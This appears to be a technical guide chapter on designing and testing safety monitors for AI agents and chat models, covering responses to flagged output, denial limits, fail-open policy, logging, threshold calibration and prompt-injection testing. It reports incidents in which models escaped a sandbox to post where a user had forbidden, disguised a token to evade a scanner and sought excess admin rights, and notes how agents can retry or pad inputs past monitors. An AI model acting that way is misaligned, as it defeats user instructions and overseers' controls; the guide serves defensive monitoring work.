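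The test results show which routes are open, but not how many harmful actions pass through them. To estimate that, the builder can match the two records for a week of real use and have people review samples of both checked and unchecked actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and the monitor checks 8,000 of them. If the reviews suggest that 40 of the checked actions and 30 of the unchecked ones were harmful, the monitor covers 80% of all actions but only 57% of the harmful ones. If it catches 83% of the harmful actions it checks, it would still miss 53% of all harmful actions.

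Blocked routes need particular care because a single test can't show that a block will withstand repeated attempts. In another incident that OpenAI describes, a user told the long-running model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for a public coding contest told entrants to post on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up. A new model is therefore a reason to repeat the audit, even if nothing else has changed. A new tool, a new harness version or a change to the streaming settings is also a reason to repeat it.

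## What to do when a check fires or does not answer

When a detector flags text or a tool call, the monitor must respond. The response determines how badly a false alarm affects the user, and a poor response can make a correct verdict useless. The monitor must also handle checks that never return a verdict.

### Responses for text

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the stream | The answer as a whole is harmful, such as instructions for a weapon | The text that remains may mislead |
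| Replace the rest | A safer model can still help the user | The answer may change course halfway |
| Redact a span | The harm lies in a few words, such as a phone number | The surrounding text may give them away |
| Regenerate | The model made an accidental error, such as a wrong figure | It adds delay, and the detector may miss the next error |
| Mark as doubtful | The detector is often wrong and the user can check the source | Users may ignore the mark |
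| Withdraw | The text is already on the screen | The user may have read or copied it |

Stopping the reply is the simplest response, but a partial answer can be worse than no answer. For example, a monitor might stop a reply after "You can take both medicines together" and before "if your doctor agrees". The application should at least label the text as incomplete. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard partial output after a refusal.

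According to the same guide, if a classifier stops one model partway through a streamed reply, Anthropic's servers can have a second model continue from the text so far. A marker in the stream shows where the switch happened. If the reply isn't streamed, the second model starts the answer from the beginning.

When a second model answers a flagged request, Anthropic's chat apps label the answer with that model's name. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, users can turn this switching off. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a less capable model. Files, search results and saved memories can also trigger the classifier, so a notice that blames the user's message may be wrong.

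If the monitor redacts a phone number on the screen, the application should also remove it from the conversation history. Otherwise the number goes back to the model with the next prompt, and the model may repeat it.

Regeneration works well for a summary that gives revenue growth as 14% when the source gives 4%, because the monitor can send the model the right passage and have it rewrite the sentence. It works badly for harmful requests. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 95% of the time, and the detector misses 10% of those answers. With a single attempt, the chance that a harmful answer reaches the user is 9.5%. If the monitor keeps regenerating until an answer passes, the chance becomes

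$$\frac{0.095}{0.095 + 0.05} = 66\%$$

assuming independent errors and no false alarms. One or two attempts should therefore be the limit.

### What withdrawal cannot undo

Several chat services have deleted answers while users watched. 404 Media, a technology news site, described a user who asked Microsoft's Copilot what the slang word "gyatt" means. Copilot began to explain, stopped mid-sentence, deleted everything and suggested another topic. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's chatbot began to write about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then replaced the text with a stock apology. When DW, the German broadcaster, asked the same chatbot about Taiwan, an answer disappeared seconds after it was complete.

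If a service deletes an answer five seconds after showing it, a user reading four words a second has already read 20 words and has had time to copy the whole answer. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* reports that one DeepSeek user recorded the screen, which preserved the deleted text and let others watch it disappear. Deleting an answer also shows users which subjects the service filters.

Withdrawing a long answer is still worthwhile because the user may have read only the first few lines. The application also has to delete the text from the saved conversation and the user's other devices.

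### Responses for tool calls

A monitor can deny a call and give the agent a reason, ask the user, pause the session or end it.

Denying the call makes sense when the agent probably has a safer way to do the task. In one incident inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Claude Code's auto mode blocked the attempt, but the agent could still do the task with a narrower role.

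Asking the user makes sense when the decision depends on something only the user knows. In another incident, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode denied this and asked the user what to do next. Many general-purpose models ask too rarely. When Chen and colleagues tested several as judges, GPT-5.5 approved 27% of the actions it should have asked about and Claude Opus 4.7 approved 15%, while the judge they trained themselves approved 5%.

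Pausing the session makes sense when a series of actions looks suspicious and a person needs time to read it. Ending the session is safer if the agent seems to be following an attacker's instructions, or if nobody is available to review the actions. Pausing or ending the session may not stop a background program or scheduled job that the agent has already started, so the harness has to stop those separately.

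### Letting the agent continue after a denial

When a check blocks a tool call in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, the agent normally receives the reason and keeps working. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue" and argues that it makes false alarms tolerable, because each one only makes the agent retry once. At auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%, ending the session at every denial would needlessly end about a third of sessions with 100 checked tool calls, assuming independent errors.

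The evidence that agents recover from denials is encouraging but limited. In OpenAI's snapshot, described earlier, the agent found a safer way to continue after four of seven denials. Trębacz and colleagues report that, across OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. They don't explain how they decided which solutions were acceptable.

An agent can use the reason given for a denial to get around the check, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it disguised a login token that a scanner had blocked. The reason should therefore state the harm to avoid, such as "this would send a password outside the company", but not the pattern that the detector matched.

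Users need a way to correct a wrong denial without switching the monitor off. In Codex, a user can select a denied action and approve it for one retry. OpenAI says this approval covers only that exact action, and the retry still goes through the reviewer, which can deny it again if the company's policy doesn't allow an override.

### Why repeated denials need a limit

Each new attempt gives the judge another chance to miss a harmful action. Auto mode's judge missed 17% of overeager actions. If an agent kept trying different versions of a harmful action against a judge with that miss rate, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one version getting through would be 43% after three attempts ($1 - 0.83^3$) and 98% after 20. Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge that blocks one version will tend to block similar ones, but the risk still grows with each attempt.

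Auto mode stops the agent after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session and hands control to the user. False alarms alone should rarely reach the second limit, since at a false alarm rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 harmless calls to produce 20 denials. But false alarms can cluster when a whole task looks suspicious, as an authorized security test might.

Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that alternated between forbidden and harmless requests would trigger only the second limit.

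When Claude Code runs unattended in auto mode and reaches either limit, it ends the process because nobody is there to take over. This prevents new actions but can leave a task half done, for example with a database copied and the old version not yet removed. Builders of unattended agents should have the harness save a list of completed steps and alert someone.

### Retrying an action that may already have happened

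A denied call has not run, so the agent can safely try an alternative. A call that times out after it reaches the tool is harder to handle, because the tool may have sent an email or made a payment even though no reply came back.

Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, tested agents that had to send an invoice, create a support ticket or charge a payment in a simulated service after the first attempt had timed out. That attempt had failed, had succeeded or was still in progress, and the agent could check which.

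Two OpenAI models given the original instructions correctly completed the task in 39 of the 576 cases where the first attempt had failed. They usually left it undone. The instructions called for exactly one invoice, ticket or charge, and the models seem to have read this as a limit on attempts. In a second experiment, adding a sentence explaining that "exactly one" referred to the final result raised the number of successes from 10 of 288 cases to 276. Giving the agent explicit steps for checking and retrying raised it to all 288.

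The models never caused a duplicate or unauthorized effect in these tests, but in six cases one model repeated a request after learning that the first was still in progress. The simulated controls denied five of these retries, and the service ignored the sixth because it carried the same operation key, an identifier that marks two requests as the same. When Retinraj replayed the six retries with no control to block them, on a simulated service that didn't reserve the key for a request in progress, all six produced duplicates.

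These experiments concern tools that time out and don't test how agents react to a judge's denial. But they show how much an agent's recovery can depend on the wording of its instructions. Those instructions should explain how to check whether an uncertain action happened and when to repeat it. If the monitor itself times out before a call runs, it should also tell the agent that the action has not happened and whether the agent may try again.

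### When the monitor does not answer

A check can time out, an overloaded server can reject it, or it can return a verdict the software can't read. When this happens, a monitor that fails open lets the output or action proceed unchecked, and one that fails closed blocks it.

The choice depends on the cost of each error. Let $p$ be the chance that the unchecked action is harmful, $H$ the cost of the harm and $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless action. Failing closed is cheaper on average if

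$$pH > (1-p)B$$

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each needless block wastes a minute, failing closed (blocking actions when the check doesn't answer) is worthwhile when the harmful action would set work back by more than 999 minutes, or about 17 hours. Deleting a database with no backup easily exceeds that, but creating an untidy file doesn't.

Rare timeouts add up over a long session. Suppose the monitor allows 2 seconds per check and 1% of checks take longer. In a session of 100 calls, the chance of at least one timeout is

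$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63\%$$

In most sessions of this length, at least one check will time out, which interrupts the session if the monitor fails closed and lets a call through unchecked if it fails open. Repeating each timed-out check once would cut the chance of an unresolved timeout to about 1%, if the second check is independent of the first. The two checks aren't independent during an overload, and retries add to the load, so the monitor should wait before retrying and stop after one or two attempts.

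Suspicious calls can also be more likely to time out. The two-stage judge in the earlier example took 3.3 seconds for a call that its first stage had flagged, so a 2-second limit would cut off every second-stage check. A monitor that failed open would then run the calls it had flagged. When the second stage times out, the monitor should fall back on the first stage's verdict and block the call. An attacker might also pad a call with extra text to slow the check, which is another reason not to fail open on risky actions.

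According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code uses its own classifier if Anthropic's server doesn't offer checks for a session. If the server does check the session but returns no verdict for an action, because of a timeout, a cut-off response or an unreadable result, Claude Code denies the action. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

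Software should read a judge's verdict strictly, because the reply may not follow the expected format. If a judge is supposed to answer "allow" or "block", a program that only searches the reply for "allow" would approve "do not allow this". The program should treat anything other than an exact "allow" as no verdict or as a block.

When a check does not answer, a sensible policy for most agents is to block actions that are hard to undo (fail closed) and allow file reads and local edits (fail open). Fixed rules that run on the user's own machine can still block the worst actions when a remote judge is down.

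A user takes around nine seconds to read a 50-token chunk of text, so after the first chunk, the monitor can often repeat a check that gets no answer before the user notices a delay. If the second attempt also gets no answer, a general chatbot might show the text and check it later, while a service that gives medical advice should stop and explain that it can't continue.

If the backup model in Anthropic's replacement system is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal. A service that hasn't reserved enough capacity for it will therefore refuse more requests when it is busiest.

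### What to log for later review

Batch review can find what the inline check missed only if the log contains more than the flagged cases.

| What to record | What reviewers can find |
|---|---|
| Every proposed call, including denied ones | An agent that tried several versions until one passed |
| The exact input to the detector, with its score and verdict | Misses caused by missing context |
| Timeouts, unreadable verdicts and what happened next | Actions that ran unchecked |
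| The actual effect, from the receiving system's records | Duplicates, and denied actions that happened anyway |
| User overrides and complaints | Likely false alarms |
| Versions of the detector, rules and threshold | Errors that began with an update |

Retinraj records proposals, decisions and effects separately because of a mistake in an earlier set of 12 test runs. Ten runs seemed successful because the client's invoice existed at the end, but in two of those the agent had also sent an invoice to an unauthorized address. A log of only the final goal would not have shown this.

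A dashboard that counts errors won't show refusals from Anthropic's servers, because they have the same status code as successful answers. Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and another for each answer from a backup model, and setting an alert on the gap between the two counts. OpenAI tracks added delay, user overrides and the commands that its reviewer flags most often.

Reviewers should start with the actions that ran unchecked, then read the calls that a first stage flagged and a second stage cleared, since auto mode's second stage clears some calls that were correctly flagged. They should also read calls that passed soon after the judge denied something similar. Finally, they need a random sample of everything else, because harmful output that no detector flagged won't appear in any of these groups.

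The log will contain the phone numbers, passwords and dangerous instructions that the monitor blocked, so the builder has to restrict who can read it and set a date for deleting it.

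## Setting thresholds and testing the monitor

To set a monitor's threshold, the builder needs labelled cases and has to decide how many false alarms to tolerate. The monitor then runs in shadow mode, scoring live traffic without blocking anything, before it starts to block in stages. The builder has to test it again when the models or the traffic change.

### Collecting labelled cases

Harmless cases are easy to get from ordinary traffic, but the test set should also include many that resemble attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for signs of prompt injection in records of tool calls. One flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that looked suspicious.

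Real examples of dangerous actions are scarce, because an agent has to attempt one in a real session and someone has to notice. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions for its test of auto mode. Builders usually add synthetic cases, but they should report results on the two kinds separately because the miss rates can differ. Auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions and 5.7% of the synthetic leaks.

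Reviewers also need a written rule for what counts as dangerous. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a language model drafted a rule for each behaviour from a short description and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers then revised the drafts by hand. Each rule contains a definition, a procedure for deciding, and worked examples from sessions that people had checked.

The builder should divide the cases into separate sets for training the detector, choosing the threshold and running the final test. A detector usually does better on cases it was trained on, so a threshold chosen on those cases will be wrong for new ones.

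### How many false alarms are tolerable

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 judged calls a week, of which 100 are dangerous, and the monitor has auto mode's error rates.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |

Only about one alarm in six is real, even though the monitor flags just 0.4% of harmless calls. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is

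$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of calls that are dangerous (the base rate), $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate. With the same monitor, precision depends heavily on the base rate:

| Dangerous calls | Alarms that are real |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |

Published tests mostly use base rates near the top of this table. In the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One detector they tested themselves had an AUROC of 87.9%, but if 2% of sessions contained an attack, it would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one.

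*StepShield* (2026) reports that 60% of its best judge's alarms were real, at what it calls a realistic base rate of 8.1%. That judge caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour and flagged 5.6% of harmless cases, so at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a base rate of 8%, taken from the share of users' requests that are malicious, and acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. A builder can estimate the true rate by reviewing a random sample of calls, but the sample has to be large. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 will contain no dangerous calls about 37% of the time.

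Snowflake, a cloud data company, reviewed 610 sessions that its detector of dangerous agent activity had flagged. Reviewers confirmed 21 of them, a precision of 3.4%. They classed 2 more as candidates and 26 as needing more context. The other 561 were authorised work, such as security reviews and permission checks. Even if all 28 uncertain cases were real, precision would be 8%. At ten minutes per review, finding the 21 would have taken about 100 hours, or nearly 5 hours per confirmed case.

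Snowflake did this review before letting the detector block anything, and it warns that the figures don't represent accuracy in production. They also don't measure how often the detector missed something, because the reviewers read only flagged sessions.

The number of false alarms a team tolerates should depend on their consequences. If people review every alarm, the limit is their time. A team that can review 200 alarms a week and expects about 80 of them to be real can tolerate about 120 false ones. With 99,900 harmless calls a week, that means a false-positive rate of 0.12%. Small errors in this rate can add a lot of work for reviewers. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter whose false-positive rate is 1.5% instead of the intended 1%, which raises the number of legitimate emails sent to analysts from 500 to 750 a day.

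If the monitor blocks calls directly, false alarms per session are a better guide. At 0.4% per call, the chance of at least one false block in a session of 200 judged calls is

$$1 - 0.996^{200} = 55\%$$

assuming independent errors. To keep false blocks to one session in 20, the rate per call would have to be about 0.026%.

### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, the builder scores $n$ harmless cases that the detector has not trained on and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a tolerable false-positive rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

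$$k = \lceil (n + 1)(1 - \alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor flags any score above it. With 10,000 harmless cases and a tolerable rate of 0.4%, $k$ is 9,961, so 39 of the harmless cases score above the threshold. The method needs at least 249 harmless cases for a rate of 0.4%, since with fewer there is no position $k$ in the list.

This is called conformal calibration. It guarantees that the false-positive rate will, on average, be no higher than $\alpha$, provided that future harmless cases come from the same mix as the sample. *ConformalGuard* does not recommend relying on this guarantee when the traffic changes. The method also does not improve the detector's ability to separate harmful cases from harmless ones, so the builder still has to measure recall at the chosen threshold. If recall is too low, the builder has to either accept more false alarms or use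 a better detector.

A judge that outputs only "block" or "allow" provides no score on which to set a threshold, but a builder who runs the model can often get one. Abbasi and colleagues asked their judge whether an action served a goal the user hadn't set, and used the probability it assigned to the word "true" as the score.

If one alarm stops a whole session, the threshold should be set for sessions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk in this way, as the chance that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step. With scores where higher means more suspicious, this is

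$$P\left(\max_t s_t > \lambda \mid \text{safe}\right)$$

where $s_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is the threshold. The builder can use the same procedure as before, with the highest score in each harmless session as a single case.

Calculating the session rate from the rate per call is less reliable, because false alarms cluster in certain sessions. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested a probe that warns when an agent is about to reveal a secret to another agent that keeps asking for it. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 5% per call would have produced at least one flag in about 69% of the sessions in which the agent never gave in. The measured figure was 59%.

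A threshold strict enough to stop only one in 20 sessions without a leak caught 10 of the 38 leaking sessions in time, while the threshold set per call had caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls. Raghav chose the strict threshold using the test sessions to show this trade-off. When he instead set it using the sessions that trained the probe, it flagged 29% of the sessions without a leak, nearly six times the 5% target.

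### Running in shadow, then blocking in stages

A shadow run can reveal false alarms that tests on labelled cases missed. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor with a rule that treats repeated stock phrases as a sign of invented content. On its first day in shadow, the rule flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeat, and it would have done so every day. The developers changed the rule to ignore short repeated fields, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm.

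Those 26 days without an alarm are good evidence that the fix worked, but a broken monitor would also raise no alarms. The builder should therefore plant a few harmless test cases that the monitor ought to flag, as in the coverage audit described earlier.

As in any batch review, reviewers should read a random sample of the calls that passed as well as the alarms.

Shadow mode can't show how an agent reacts to a denial, because the agent never receives one. Blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next, so *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) argues for measuring the monitor and the agent together.

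It therefore makes sense to start by blocking only the actions that are hardest to undo, and only for a small group of users. For less serious actions, the monitor can prompt the user for approval instead. The builder can extend blocking to more users if the number of false blocks per session matches the shadow run and agents still finish their tasks. If false blocks increase or agents finish fewer tasks, the builder should be able to return to shadow mode by changing one setting.

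### When models or traffic change

A threshold that raises no false alarms in testing can raise many on new traffic. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) chose a threshold that raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. When the requests and the format of the source material changed, the monitor flagged 7.8% of new harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. The chosen threshold had also caught only 1 of 19 harmful cases for the first model, compared with 11 of 19 at a less strict threshold.

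New tools can have the same effect. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced every familiar tool name with one that a detector had not seen in training, the detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. A company that connects its agent to new tools should therefore expect to set the threshold again.

Between full tests, software can compare the detector's recent scores with those from the time of calibration. One common measure is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

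$$D = \max_s \left| F_{\text{now}}(s) - F_{\text{then}}(s) \right|$$

Here $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. If 5% of scores were above 0.5 at calibration and 12% are now, $D$ is at least 0.07. Computing $D$ requires no labels, so this check can run every day, but a large $D$ can come from either more attacks or a change in harmless traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) advises treating such alarms as a reason to investigate, because long conversations and spikes in traffic can also set them off.

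According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the company expects to test monitors after new monitor versions or signs that the models have become riskier, such as a model taking dangerous actions that can't be undone. A new model may need a new test even if the monitor is unchanged, because the new model may make different mistakes from the old model.

### What small samples hide

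Auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from about 9 misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. A judge with a true miss rate of 9% would miss 9 or more of the 52 about 4% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 30% would miss 9 or fewer about 3% of the time. In the example with 100 dangerous calls a week, the monitor might catch between 70 and 91.

The number of cases needed for a given margin of error is approximately

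$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1 - p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the expected rate and $d$ is the margin. To measure a miss rate of about 17% to within 5 percentage points, a builder needs around 220 dangerous cases, more than four times as many as Anthropic had. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes nearly 1,400.

A result of zero also has a margin of error. If none of $n$ independent trials produces an event, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). The 26 days without an alarm are therefore compatible with a rate of about one false alarm every nine days. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, and they report an upper limit of 0.4% on its false-positive rate.

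These calculations assume the cases are independent. Ten calls from one session or ten runs of one attack provide less information than ten unrelated cases.

### Why fixed attack sets overstate protection

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from a prompt-injection test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, so it couldn't have tuned its safeguards to them.

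If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks like these could be up to about 0.4%. If repeating a scenario nearly always gave the same result, there were effectively only 72 independent trials, and the rate could be up to about 4%.

The test also gives little evidence about what auto mode adds. Without auto mode or any other permission check, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it comes from about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from 2 to 0 could easily be chance. In the same test, OpenAI's Auto-review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%. This is much clearer evidence that a monitor helped, although more attacks got through than with auto mode.

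The testers had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, whereas real attackers can tailor theirs to the system they are attacking. Later that month, the security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported successful prompt injections against Opus 5 in auto mode, from a small sample. This is consistent with the 720 failures, because a system can resist a fixed set of attacks and still be vulnerable to one designed for it.

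Only one of the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included attackers who adapt to the detector. In their own experiments, a detector that relied partly on the length of tool results caught 77% of attacks, but only 3% after the researchers made the injected text 1,200 characters longer. They changed only the records, so they don't know whether the longer injections would still have fooled an agent.

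Fixed test sets can also have wording that gives the attacks away. In the AgentDojo records that Abbasi and colleagues used, at least one of five standard phrases appeared in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no harmless session, so a simple search for those phrases would look like an almost perfect detector. Several detectors they trained on another attack set, AgentDrift, did no better than guessing on AgentDojo.

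A builder should therefore keep some attacks secret from the monitor's developers and pay people to find new ones. Apollo Research kept attacks secret in the retest of auto mode described earlier, where the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% may slightly understate how often the new judge misses attacks, because it includes attacks that Anthropic used to improve the judge. On the held-out attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one missed about 8% of them. That still suggests the judge improved on attacks its developers hadn't seen. Testing both versions on the same attacks also makes a small improvement easier to detect.

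### What a test report should contain

The table lists the information a buyer or reviewer needs, with the figures available for auto mode. Most of these figures come from Anthropic's articles of March and August 2026, and the coverage figure comes from the outside stress test described earlier.

| What to report | Why it matters | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on real cases | Invented cases may be easier to catch | 83% of 52 overeager actions |
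| Recall on synthetic cases | They provide larger samples of rare attacks | 94.3% of 1,000 attempted leaks |
| False alarms per session | One false alarm can interrupt a whole task | No figure, but 0.4% per call |
| Lateness | Recall counts a stop after the harm as a success | Checks finish before the call runs |
| Median and slowest-1% delay | An average hides long waits | No figure |
| Coverage | Recall omits actions that were never checked | 64% of harmful actions in the stress test |
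| Cost | It may limit how much the monitor can check | "A small number of extra tokens" per call |

The on-time rate described earlier measures lateness for streamed text, but for a coding agent the report needs a definition of "on time". Apollo Research points out that a monitor could act when the agent writes a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Acting early risks blocking harmless drafts, while waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm.

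Each rate should come with the number of cases behind it and the versions of the model and monitor. *What Can Be Enforced?* also recommends reporting recall at every possible false-positive rate, so that readers who would tolerate more or fewer false positives can find the relevant figure. It also recommends listing how the testers varied the attacks.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures. Snowflake quotes 98.2% accuracy for fast detection models, but in the example with 100 dangerous calls in 100,000, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.
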